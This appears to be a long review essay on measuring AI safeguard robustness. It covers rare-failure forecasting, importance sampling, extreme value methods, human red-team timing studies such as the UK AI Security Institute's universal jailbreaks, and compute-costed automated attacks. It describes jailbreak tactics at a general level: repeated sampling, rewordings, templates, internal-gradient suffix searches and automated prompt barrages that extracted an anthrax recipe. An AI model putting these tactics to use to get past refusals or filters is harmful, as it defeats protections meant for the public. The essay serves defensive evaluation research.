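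Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits to a plan and the attacker responds to it. Planners usually assume the attacker knows a great deal. In the patrolling games that *Who Let the Guards Out* (2024) describes, the intruder already knows everything about the patrol, so the defender randomizes the schedule.

Los Angeles International Airport began using a system of this kind, called ARMOR, in 2007. According to *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016), it randomized checkpoints on the roads into the airport and dog patrols inside the terminals. Its effect on attackers is hard to measure because attacks are rare. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) reports that police seized significantly more guns and drugs after they began using ARMOR, and that they kept using it for ten years. These results are encouraging, but they do not show how many attacks the system prevented.

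*Human-Agent Decision-making* also describes experiments in which defenders got better results by modelling attackers as imperfectly rational. But a schedule that relies on attackers making certain mistakes can do worse against an attacker who doesn't make them.

### When a probability binds an attacker

Each of these figures is an upper limit on how likely even the best attacker in an *attacker class* is to succeed. An attacker class is all attackers with a given level of skill, money, time and access, such as thieves with three guesses who know nothing about the customer. If a tester hires ten people and counts how often they succeed, the result doesn't show that an eleventh person with the same resources could do no better.

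The probability must also come from a random choice made by the defender. The attacker may know how the defender makes the choice, but he must not be able to see or influence the result before he acts. The airport's percentages would not hold if he could phone someone in terminal A and ask whether the dogs were there.

Finally, the calculation has to describe the attacker's access correctly. The 0.03% chance of guessing a random PIN is correct for three blind guesses, but some attackers aren't limited to those. Bonneau and colleagues explain that cash machines and payment terminals count wrong guesses separately. A thief with a handheld card reader, which banks issue for online payments, can therefore usually make six guesses, which doubles his chance to 0.06%. A mugger can use the same reader to check whether his victim has given him the real PIN. Other researchers found a way to make purchases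 without knowing the PIN.

### Applying this to AI safeguards

Many AI filters give the same text the same verdict every time, and they contain no randomly chosen secret that the attacker must guess. Training involves random numbers, and the developer may keep the filter's workings private, but neither fact lets anyone calculate how likely the best attacker is to find a wording that gets through. An encryption key also stays fixed, but it is safe because every value was equally likely to be chosen and wrong guesses reveal almost nothing. A filter's mistakes tend to follow patterns, which an attacker can learn from its refusals.

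A language model's outputs are partly random, but an attacker can send the same request repeatedly. If a model refuses a request 99.9% of the time, an attacker who sends it 693 times has an even chance of getting at least one answer. Like the bank, the developer could close an account after three refusals. Each account would then give the attacker about a 0.3% chance, and he would need 231 accounts for even odds. This calculation applies to only one wording of the request. Another wording might work half the time, and no bound covers all the wordings an attacker could try.

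A developer could add secret randomness by training ten different filters and choosing one at random for each request. If no text could fool more than one of the ten, no attacker would have more than a 10% chance per try. But the developer would have to show that no text fools two or more filters, which is as hard as showing that a single filter has no failures. And if tries were unlimited, an attacker with a 10% chance per try would have better than even odds of succeeding within seven tries.

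Random checks, like random patrols, are more promising because an attacker cannot predict them. Suppose human reviewers read a random 5% of all requests. An attacker who needs 300 tries to find a jailbreak has only about one chance in five million of avoiding review every time, however he words his requests. This helps only if the reviewers recognise attacks and can connect requests he sends from different accounts. Someone who copies a working jailbreak from the internet may need only one try, which has a 95% chance of going unread.

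## Forecasting rare failures from samples

A developer who cannot calculate a limit on failures can still try to estimate how often they happen. The 3/*n* rule limits what ordinary testing can show, and a popular chatbot may answer billions of queries a day. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that, at that scale, behaviour nobody saw during development is likely to show up in use.

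Researchers have tried two ways around the limit. One is to make failures more frequent during the test, then correct the estimate for the increase. The other is to measure how close each query came to failing and extrapolate to larger numbers of queries.

### Making failures common and correcting for it

The first approach is importance sampling. The safeguard in the earlier example failed on one request in a million, because one request in 10,000 had an unusual phrasing and the safeguard missed 1% of those. A tester who suspects the phrasing can use it in half of the test requests, which is 5,000 times its usual share. About 50 of every 10,000 test requests then get through. The tester counts each one as 1/5,000 of a failure, which gives 0.01 failures per 10,000 requests. This is the correct rate of one in a million.

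*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested this on very small language models with one, two or four layers. Wu and Hilton fed the models random strings, such as strings of English words or fragments of computer code, and asked how often a model would choose one particular next token (a word or piece of a word). The true probabilities lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured these by running about 4.3 billion random inputs through the model, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

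Two of their methods used importance sampling, one of them by adapting other researchers' algorithm for finding jailbreaks. Two others fitted a probability distribution to numbers inside the model and calculated how often those numbers would produce the rare token. Importance sampling gave better estimates, but it requires finding some failures first.

Wu and Hilton illustrate this with a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, so a search for one would fail and give a probability estimate of zero. But the probability is easy to calculate by treating the hash as random. How rare a failure is and how hard it is to find are therefore separate questions. A search would also give an estimate of zero for the signature backdoor described earlier, even though the holder of the key can trigger it at will.

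The same thing happens in practice. When Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, the importance sampling estimates for the rarest tokens were often exactly zero because the search had found nothing. The better of the two methods based on the model's internal numbers tended to overestimate instead. Their own method estimates the probability in stages, much as one could estimate a one-in-a-billion event from nine steps that each have a one-in-ten chance. It was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token.

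The best method depends on how much worse it is to underestimate a danger than to overestimate it. The "true" values are also imprecise for the smallest probabilities, since a probability of one in a billion is estimated from about four occurrences in 4.3 billion runs. Nobody has shown that these results hold for large models, natural requests or whole answers.

### The risk of a single query

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, studied whole answers from larger models. They sent 313 plainly harmful questions, without jailbreaks, to five openly available models to see how often a model answers a question it usually refuses. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave only its single most likely answer, 1.6% of the questions got a harmful answer. When it answered each question 10,000 times, 74% got at least one. For Microsoft's Phi-4,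 the share rose from 1% to 27%.

Another model judged which answers were harmful, and at this scale even rare mistakes matter. If the judge wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000, it would produce at least one false alarm on about 63% of the questions. Its actual false alarm rate was probably lower, because it flagged answers to only 18% of the questions for one of the five models.

Sampling 10,000 answers to every question is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling on the answers:

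1. They altered the model's internal activations to make it refuse less often, a technique called activation steering.
2. They collected answers from this less safe version, and the judge marked the harmful ones.
3. They weighted each harmful answer by the probability that the original model would write it, divided by the probability that the altered version would.
4. They averaged these weights over all the answers, counting harmless ones as zero.

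If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as 1/100 of an answer. The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate probabilities near one in 10,000 from 500 answers. It needs access to the model's internals, which a developer has.

Some of the estimates are far too small for the researchers to check. They put the chance of a harmful answer to one question at 5 in a trillion, but their reference figures came from 10,000 answers per question. If the true probability were well below one in 10,000, a sample of that size would usually contain no harmful answers.

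A low estimate for one query is also weak evidence about similar queries. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the questions in 25 ways each, without attempting a jailbreak. For a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of answering harmfully was about one in a million, but it was 19% for the worst of the 25 rewordings.

### The worst of *n* queries

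A developer therefore needs to know how risk varies across all the queries that people send. Suppose that he chooses a threshold, such as a 10% chance of a harmful answer, and that a share *s* of queries exceeds it. If *n* queries arrive independently from the same distribution, the chance that none of them exceeds the threshold is (1 − *s*)ⁿ. The chance that the worst one does is

P = 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ.

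If one query in 100,000 is above the threshold, the formula gives:

| Number of queries | Chance that at least one exceeds the threshold |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% |

A test of 10,000 queries would therefore probably miss a kind of query that at least one of a million users would almost certainly send if each asked once. A query can exceed the threshold without causing harm, since a query with a 10% chance of a harmful answer gets a harmless answer nine times in ten.

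Angell and colleagues tested the formula on their 7,725 rewordings. They used a random 30% to estimate how many queries exceeded various thresholds, and these estimates predicted the worst risk among the other 70% well. But the test was easy because each question had 25 rewordings, so nearly every question in the second group had also appeared in the first in different words. The second group was also only about twice as large as the first.

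The formula also fails when no test query exceeds the threshold, because it then estimates *s* as zero and predicts zero risk for any number of further queries. But with about 2,300 test queries, the 3/*n* rule allows *s* to be as high as one in 770, and at that rate 10,000 further queries would almost certainly include one above the threshold. A better estimate has to use the scores of the queries that stayed below the threshold.

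### Extending the tail

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast rare failures using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. A query's *elicitation probability* is the chance that it draws out a given harmful behaviour. They use a much smaller test to forecast the highest elicitation probability among *n* queries.

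Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*, and assume that the largest scores follow the Gumbel type. They then plot each of the ten highest scores in the test against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. If the assumption is right, these points lie close to a straight line. Extending the line to a share of 1/*n* gives the forecast for *n* queries.

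On such a line, the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the most dangerous query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁹, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast is 10⁻⁴ for 10,000 queries and about 10⁻²·⁷, or one in 470, for 100,000. A test in which every query looked extremely safe can therefore still indicate a risk of failure at larger numbers of queries.

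To test the method, Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. For each, a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out the answer. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast how two Claude models and their base versions (before safety training) would respond to 10,000 to 90,000. For most of this work, they measured the probability that a model would produce one fixed sentence containing the answer, because they could calculate it without sampling. This measure misses responses that give the same information in other words.

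The paper compares its method with a simpler one, the log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table converts the average errors, which the paper measures on a logarithmic scale, into the factor by which a typical forecast was too high or too low.

| What they forecast | Gumbel method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among *n* queries | 47 | 235 |
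| Share of queries above a threshold | 6 | 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer when each of *n* queries is sent once | 19 | 330 |

The Gumbel method is clearly better than the log-normal method, though an error by a factor of 47 is still large. Its forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. They were too low, and so falsely reassuring, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

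A smaller experiment came closer to real misuse. Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a key piece of the dangerous information. When no test query had reached an elicitation probability of 50% but one in the larger set did, the forecast correctly predicted that one would 75% of the time.

### Forecasts that come out too low

The method did less well in a later test on real users' messages. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*) applied it to prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. They forecast the highest probability, for any prompt, that a response would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for another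 2,050 prompts.

Nobody was attacking these models, and the two sets of prompts came from the same source. Schwarzer and Niekum explain that the forecast works only if the scores keep following a straight line far beyond the test and the test includes the kinds of query that turn out to be most dangerous. Suppose one query in 100,000 is in an odd format that a model handles badly. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of containing none of these, in which case all ten scores that determine the line come from other queries. If a million users each sent one query, about ten would be in that format.

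A better way of fitting the line would not solve this if common queries carry little information about rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum instead propose training the model so that its highest scores follow the forecast. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. But the training data would have to include the rare kinds of query, which is impossible for attacks that nobody has invented yet.

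### When somebody chooses the queries

These methods suit casual misuse, where many people ask for something harmful in their own words and mostly give up when the model refuses. A developer can sample past requests or run a small trial, then estimate how many harmful answers to expect as the number of users grows. If one in 100,000 of these requests has at least an even chance of getting a harmful answer, a million requests should include about ten like it and produce at least five harmful answers on average. Jones and colleagues also suggest updating the forecast as new queries come in, which would help if users' habits change gradually.

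An importance sampling estimate for ordinary users doesn't apply to an attacker who deliberately searches for failures. In the importance sampling example, one in 200 of the tester's requests got through, but he weighted the results by how rarely ordinary users write such requests and reported a rate of one in a million. An attacker who sent the same requests would succeed as often as the tester did, one time in 200. Wu and Hilton note that any red-teaming method can be used for importance sampling if the tester can calculate the weights, so a single search can produce both the rate for ordinary users and the rate for an attacker.

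The worst-of-*n* formula has the same limitation. If one query in 100,000 exceeds the threshold, 10,000 random queries have about a 10% chance of including one that does. If one in 1,000 of an attacker's queries exceeds it, 10,000 of them are almost certain to include one. If the attacker also learns from the responses, the share *s* of queries above the threshold changes during the attack, so no single value of *s* can be used in the formula.

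An attacker may not need much skill. Phi-4 would answer the question about xenophobic attitudes harmfully about once in a million times, so sending it 250 times would have about a 0.02% chance of success. If the attacker instead used those 250 queries to send each of the 25 rewordings ten times, the most effective rewording alone would give an 88% chance, on Angell and colleagues' estimates. Phi-4 is a small model and the request was fairly mild, and Grok-3 refused to reword four questions because they concerned biological risks, so the result may not hold for the requests that worry developers most.

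The researchers do not claim to have covered such attackers. Jones and colleagues describe the adversaries in their misuse experiments as "non-adaptive" and say that real ones may adjust their queries to the model. They studied changes in the number of queries and left changes in the kind of query to future work. Parulekar and Liu say that their estimates are "not certified bounds on harmful behavior under arbitrary deployment prompts". Wu and Hilton give jailbreaks as a reason to study rare outputs, because an attacker can make rare inputs much more common.

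A developer can still forecast the results of an attacker whose method stays fixed, if the developer can run that method and sample the queries it produces. Jones and colleagues forecast which of two models writing attack queries, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku, would find the more dangerous query for the same money. The forecasts were right in 63% of 223 comparisons, while always picking the more frequent winner would have been right in 54%. When the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. Each forecast applies only to the attack program that produced the sample, so a developer would need new data for each new program and might first see that program's queries during a real attack.

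## Experiments with human attackers

A developer can invite people to attack the system and record how much work it takes them to get through. This is useful because the developer cannot sample the queries of future attackers, who will invent new attacks. People argued for such experiments before AI safeguards existed.

### Effort in place of time

Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, wanted to measure security the way engineers measure reliability, by how a system behaves in use. Official ratings at the time, such as the levels in the US government's Orange Book, mostly reflected which protections the designers had built in. A higher-rated system might well hold out longer against attackers, but nobody could tell from the rating whether it would.

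They looked for a counterpart in security to each part of reliability theory:

| Reliability | Security |
|---|---|
| Fault | Vulnerability |
| Failure | Breach |
| The inputs that a system meets in use | The attackers and what they do, together with normal use |
| Time until the next failure | Attacker's effort until the next breach |

Measuring effort instead of time was the biggest departure from reliability theory. A system can run for years without a breach because nobody attacks it. An attacker can study the software at home or practise on another system, and none of those hours appear in the target's records. A bribe takes no time, and its chance of success depends on its size. Littlewood and colleagues wanted a measure of effort that would cover all of this, including the attacker's money, time, skill and experience.

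If E is the effort that the next breach will take, the probability that the system survives an attack of effort *e* is

R(*e*) = P(E > *e*).

Someone could then claim, for example, that a system has a 90% chance of withstanding 100 hours of work by a professional. One measure of this kind for an AI safeguard is its *cost to break*, which is the time, money or computation an attacker of a stated class needs to find a working jailbreak.

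To work out the chance of a breach in the coming year from R(*e*), the owner would also have to know how much effort attackers will spend during the year. Littlewood and colleagues left that question aside, partly because the information is hard to get. They also thought it more natural to describe security as the ability to resist a given effort than to average over all the attackers who might turn up.

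### What the proposal left open

Effort has no obvious unit, because an expert's hour counts for more than a beginner's, and neither can easily be converted into the size of a bribe.

Reward is also complicated, because it may be money, revenge or satisfied curiosity, less whatever the attacker would lose if caught. The reward he expects determines how much effort he will spend, and it generally differs from the owner's loss. Littlewood and colleagues pointed out that an attacker can gain something even from failing. Someone who has tried 900 of 1,000 possible passwords without success could sell the list to another attacker, who would then need at most 100 tries.

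The two sides also assign different probabilities to the same breach. Even an owner who knew every weakness in his system would not know which attacks were coming. The attacker chooses the attacks but does not know which will work. The owner may also miss some breaches. If an observer in a security test could see every breach, including those the owner missed, the owner could learn how much too optimistic his estimates were and correct them for real use. This works only if the attacks in the test resemble the later ones.

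For anyone who wants a failure rate, the crucial question is whether breaches come at random. If they do, each unit of effort has the same small chance λ of producing a breach, and

R(*e*) = e^(−λ*e*).

This is the exponential distribution, which engineers commonly use for the time between failures. If a breach took 100 hours of attack on average, the system would have a 37% chance of surviving the next 100 hours, however many it had already survived.

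Littlewood and colleagues saw reasons to doubt that an attacker's chance of success per hour stays constant. A sensible attacker tries the most promising ideas first, so his chance should fall over time. But he also learns from his failures, which should raise it. The two effects might roughly cancel out. An owner who faces many attackers one after another, each giving up early, might also see a nearly constant rate. Nobody knew whether the rate was constant in practice, or whether R(*e*) falls to zero, which would mean that unlimited effort always succeeds.

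The pattern of breaches can change completely after the first one. Some vulnerabilities let the attacker back in with hardly any further effort, so breaches then come in clusters. A universal jailbreak has the same effect.

Attackers also drop methods that have failed and invent ones that nobody had imagined, so security never has a fixed operational profile. Littlewood and colleagues were not sure that this ruled out using probability. Nature also produces inputs in ordinary reliability work that engineers could have anticipated but did not, and the two kinds of surprise may look much the same to the system's owner.

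They called their work "somewhat tentative" and said they were far from being able to give figures for particular systems. They advised starting with systems that needed only modest security, because only those would give researchers enough breaches to study.

### Students as attackers

They suggested having "tame" attackers target a chosen system, recording what the attackers did and interviewing them about it. Some of the group had already started a pilot. *On measurement of operational security* (Brocklehurst, Littlewood and colleagues, 1994) described the pilot as a test of whether collecting such data was feasible.

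Two members of that team, Erland Jonsson and Tomas Olovsson of Chalmers University in Sweden, used experiments at the university to build a model of how attackers behave. Their *Security intrusion process* (1997) describes how they invited undergraduates to break into a distributed computer system (one spread over several machines) and continuously recorded data on the students' attempts.

The attackers had permission and worked under controlled conditions. In his doctoral thesis, *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective* (1996), Jonsson assumed that effort combined several factors, including the attacker's education, skill and experience, the resources he used, the hours he worked, his time online and the computer time he used.

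In *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, Jonsson and Olovsson (1997) proposed that an attack has three phases. In the learning phase, attackers are still finding their way around and rarely succeed, except by luck. In the standard phase, they succeed considerably more often. In the innovative phase, success becomes rare again, presumably because attackers have used up the standard methods and must invent their own.

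Most of the attacks occurred in the standard phase. The breaches in that phase looked statistically alike, and the times between them fitted an exponential distribution. Jonsson and Olovsson concluded that traditional reliability modelling methods might apply to security.

This result answers one of the 1993 questions for one kind of attack, but the evidence is limited. Jonsson wrote in the thesis only that an exponential distribution was "not improbable" for this phase. A statistical test can fail to rule out a distribution because the distribution is right, or because there are too few breaches to show that it is wrong.

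The result also covers the least worrying part of an attack. A constant breach rate makes sense while students try standard methods on a system with many holes, since each hole they find is only one of many. If the owner has already closed the well-known holes, standard methods achieve little and attackers must invent new ones. Breaches then become rare, so an experiment collects few of them and gives little evidence about how they are spaced.

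Undergraduates may also be poor stand-ins for people who attack systems professionally or for a cause. A professional might reach the innovative phase on the first day and stay in it for months if the reward were large enough. The students' breach rate applied only to them and to the system they attacked, and another system would have needed another experiment.

### Timing attacks on AI safeguards

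The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading AI models, now runs experiments similar to those Littlewood and colleagues asked for, but uses professionals instead of students. Its red team tries to find a universal jailbreak and records how long this takes. A universal jailbreak counts as strong only if the forbidden information it extracts is about as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would give.

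The best-known result comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which compares two models released six months apart. On requests about biological misuse, an expert needed about 10 minutes to break the older model and over 7 hours to break the newer one. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, gave further timings in a talk. His *State of Jailbreaks* explains that the same model's safeguards can be strong in one domain and weak in another, and that safeguards also vary widely between companies. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 (2026), which describes how the company and outside experts tested the model, gives a later figure.

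| Model | Harmful requests | Time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Older of two models, six months apart | Biological misuse | About 10 minutes |
| Newer of the two | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| One model, in its best-defended domain | Biological misuse | About 5 hours |
| The same model | Other harmful requests | About 10 minutes |
| Recent models from two companies | Biological misuse | About 30 minutes for one, 5 hours for the other |
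| GPT-5.5, tested in 2026 | Cyberattacks | 6 hours |

At the time of its report, the Institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The GPT-5.5 jailbreak worked on all the malicious cyber requests that OpenAI had supplied, including when the model carried out multi-step tasks.

An attack that was already public worked on the older model in the first pair, but the expert had to develop a new jailbreak for the newer one. In Jonsson and Olovsson's terms, the first attack belongs to the standard phase and the second to the innovative phase. This difference may matter more than the difference in hours, because anyone can copy a public attack, and the Institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its expert to develop a new one.

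The Institute says the newer model held out longer because companies had improved safety training, repaired jailbreaks faster, and added monitoring such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which check conversations as they happen. Davies says that the Institute's red team had found several weaknesses in those classifiers and worked with Anthropic to fix them. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness in data from a public attack competition that the Institute ran with Gray Swan AI, so more capable models are not automatically harder to break.

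These times do not apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. An attacker can cheaply remove the model's trained refusals and switch off any filters around it, and the developer cannot fix a copy that someone else is running.

The hours of work needed to get a model to answer are also only a partial measure of danger. The Institute warns that a model's willingness to answer does not show whether the answer is correct or whether a novice could use it.

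### How much one timing can show

Each figure in the table comes from one attack by one expert or team on one version of a model. The same people cannot repeat the test, because they already know the jailbreak.

If times to a breach follow an exponential distribution, as in the standard phase at Chalmers, a single success after 7 hours is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true average anywhere from about 2 to 280 hours. If two models were equally hard to break, the newer one would still take at least 40 times as long about 2% of the time. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap between 10 minutes and 7 hours, but the factor of 40 is a very rough estimate. The change from a public attack to a new one is better evidence that the safeguards had improved.

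Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric" and says his team is working on better ones. He also says they have come up with more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders have made progress, so an hour of the team's work in 2026 probably achieves more than an hour did in 2024. A safeguard that takes the same time to break in both years may therefore have become stronger. The drop from the earlier 7 hours to 6 for GPT-5.5 does not show that safeguards got weaker, since the domain, the model and the attackers' tools were all different.

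Another difficulty is that counting human hours leaves out computer time. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (New York Times, 2026) describes four of the Institute's experts asking a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and eventually it gave them a recipe. The hours they spent would be a poor guide to the effort needed by someone without that algorithm. Jonsson included computer time in his list of what effort should cover, and it has since become a much larger part of the total. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI searched for universal jailbreaks automatically, using more than 700,000 hours of computing on graphics chips, which would take a single chip about 80 years.

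An invited tester may also have an easier job than a criminal. OpenAI can suspend or ban accounts that reach its risk thresholds. A tester who doesn't face this risk can send as many suspicious requests as he likes, while a criminal has to work more slowly or keep finding new accounts. The time measured in a test without bans could therefore be shorter than a criminal would need to find a method himself, though still longer than anyone would need with the tester's leaked method.

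### When nobody gets through

A test that ends without a jailbreak gives only a lower limit on the effort needed. If an expert gives up after 40 hours, a jailbreak would have taken that expert longer, but whether 41 hours or 4,000 is unknown. The same is true of automated searches. When a search by the nonprofit FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak on two models, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard…* (2026) put the cost of finding one at "above $14,200".

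If the breach rate were constant, the 3/*n* rule would apply to hours of testing. If testers worked for 300 hours in total without success, the average effort per breach would be at least 100 hours, with 95% confidence. A similar attacker working for 10 hours would have at most about a 10% chance of a breach.

But this calculation treats 100 people working for 3 hours each as equal to 10 people working for 30 hours each. Littlewood and colleagues had noticed this consequence of the exponential formula and doubted that it was reasonable. If a jailbreak takes at least 20 hours to develop, 10 people with 30 hours each might find it, but 100 people who each work alone for 3 hours will not. The total hours therefore mean little unless the tester also reports how many people took part, how long each worked and whether they shared what they learned.

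Counting people avoids assuming a constant rate. Suppose 30 people, drawn at random from some group, each work separately on a safeguard for 10 hours, and none of them breaks it. By the 3/*n* rule, we can be 95% confident that at most about 10% of the whole group would succeed in that time. This holds whether the attackers learn quickly or slowly, because it uses only the number who succeeded. It applies only to 10-hour attempts, so it doesn't limit how many of the same people might succeed in 50 hours.

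A limit of 10% still leaves room for many successful attackers. If 1% of the group could break the safeguard within 10 hours, there would be about a three in four chance that all 30 testers would fail. If 1,000 people from the same group then tried, about ten would succeed, and any of them could publish the jailbreak for the rest. Opening a test to the public can uncover what a small team missed, even if the team is better on average, because a crowd is more likely to include someone with an unusual idea. Even a low success rate also produces many successes when there are enough attempts. According to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, 1.8 million attempts on 22 anonymised models produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, and every model was vulnerable. If each behaviour came from a separate attempt, about one attempt in 29 succeeded.

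The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that testers are "drawn at random from some group". Nobody can draw a random sample of the people who will want to misuse a model next year. Testers are people who heard about the test, had the time and found the payment worthwhile. A prize attracts more effort than a request for volunteers, but someone who finds a jailbreak may decide it is worth more to them unreported. The result applies to people like the testers, given the same time and reward. A developer who wants to apply it to a well-funded group has to argue separately that the group would do no better.

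A safeguard can also pass a second test only because its developer has fixed what the first one found. After the Institute broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times, but a configuration problem prevented the Institute from checking the final version. The 6-hour figure therefore applies to an earlier version. OpenAI also hired outside red teams, and it reports that the released version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak that those teams found and OpenAI verified. This confirms that the repairs worked against those jailbreaks, but it does not measure how long it would take to find a new one.

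GPT-5.6 went through several rounds of such testing before its launch. The security company Penligent, summarising OpenAI's account, reports that the Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced the attacks and took measures against each, but the Institute expected further red teaming to find similar ones. In September 2026 OpenAI described its next model, GPT-6 Astra, as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, based partly on tests against jailbreaks from earlier rounds. It also ran new automated attacks, which are better evidence of how Astra would handle new jailbreaks than tests with old ones.

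## Experiments that price automated attacks

A program, unlike a human red team, can start from scratch as often as researchers like, attack several models in the same way, and record exactly what each attack cost. Yet most studies of automated attacks omit cost and report an attack success rate, usually the share of harmful requests that the model answered.

### What a success rate leaves out

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of two models asked for a defamatory article about a public figure. One writes it on the first try, while the other refuses nine times and complies on the tenth. If a study allows ten tries, both models have an attack success rate of 100%, although the second took ten times as many.

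More tries also raise the rate itself. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much this can matter in practice. They ran eight published attacks on three small open-weight models, using the same 50 harmful requests each time. On a model called Vicuna, an attack that keeps rewording the request beat one that wraps it in a science-fiction story by 32 percentage points. But the rewording attack could collect up to 25 answers per request, and the story attack only one. When both could collect at most five, the story attack won by 50 points. (The researchers also cut the rewording attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.)

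The rate also depends on how success is judged. One of the eight attacks translates requests into languages that models have seen little of, such as Zulu. A program that counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success gave this attack a rate of 96.0%, the highest of the eight. A language model that judged whether the answers were specific and convincing gave it 2.7%, the lowest. Nguyen and colleagues looked at 50 of Vicuna's answers and found that 31 simply translated the request back into English.

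Neither kind of judge is always stricter. In 150 cases of the story attack, a classifier trained on human preferences found no successes, while the language model found 56. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent human verdicts for comparison, so they could not measure how often each judge was wrong.

The choice of judge also matters when nobody uses a jailbreak and the same request is just sent many times. Nguyen and colleagues sent Meta's Llama 2 each of 50 requests 100 times. The refusal-phrase program counted at least one success on all 50 requests, and the language-model judge did so on 25. Some of the answers were incoherent or off topic. With only one answer per request, neither judge found any successes.

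Chouldechova and colleagues (2025), whose work Nguyen and colleagues build on, distinguish two reasons why success rates may not be comparable. The rates may measure different things, such as whether an attack works in one try or in 25, or they may measure the same thing inaccurately. A better judge would make the measurement more accurate, but a one-try rate still would not be comparable with a 25-try rate.

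Attack success rates also depend on whether the attacker can continue the conversation. Cisco (2026) tested models with single messages and with longer conversations, and the success rates differed by as much as 35 points in one direction and 55 in the other, depending on the model. Some researchers now report the attacker's effort as well as the success rate. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) reports that its defence against multi-turn attacks cut the average success rate from 74.9% to 14.5% and significantly increased the effort needed for each successful jailbreak.

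### Computation as a measure of effort

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure effort by the amount of computation an attack uses, counted in floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications of numbers). For a language model with N parameters that processes L tokens, the count is roughly

operations ≈ 2 × N × L.

A model with 7 billion parameters therefore uses about 3.5 trillion operations to write a 250-token answer. The count includes the model under attack, any other model that helps write the attack, and the model that judges the answers. Unlike time or money, the count does not depend on the hardware or its price.

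The method produces a curve of risk against computation:

1. An attack program works on each harmful request until it succeeds or has used ten queries.
2. For each number of queries up to ten, the researchers record the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded by then. This is the risk.
3. They also record the average computation spent per request up to that point, and plot the risk against it.

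The most useful single figure is the amount of computation at which the risk first reaches 50%. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured it for ten open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and three kinds of attack. The first fills in ready-made templates. The second has a language model rewrite the request after each failure. The third uses the target's internal calculations to search for a string of characters to add to the request, which takes a lot of computation because each step runs the target more than 100 times.

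The table gives results for five of the models on 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Computation is in trillions of operations.

| Model | Internal search: computation to 50% risk | Templates: computation to 50% risk | Templates: success rate within ten queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 8.2 | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 174 | 13.4 | 98% |
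| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 400 | 22.8 | 94% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | Not reached | 21.2 | 86% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, with extra safety training | 189 | 24.5 | 83% |

The largest Qwen2.5 model took 20 times as much computation to break by internal search as the smallest. Most of that increase comes from model size, since the largest model has about 15 times as many parameters and each search step takes proportionally more computation. With templates, the largest model took less than three times as much computation to break as the smallest. An attacker who can choose between the two methods will use templates, so the relevant figure for the largest model is 22.8 trillion operations, not the 400 trillion that internal search requires.

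Extra safety training increased the compute needed to break Qwen3 with templates by about 16%, but it made the internal search more effective. The search never reached 50% risk on the original model, but it did after the extra training, at 189 trillion operations. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to the training examples, which were attacks in natural language, whereas the internal search produces strings unlike anything a person would write. The training also protected against some categories of harm much better than others. With templates, the compute needed to reach 50% risk varied about fivefold between categories, with harassment at the high end and cybercrime at the low end.

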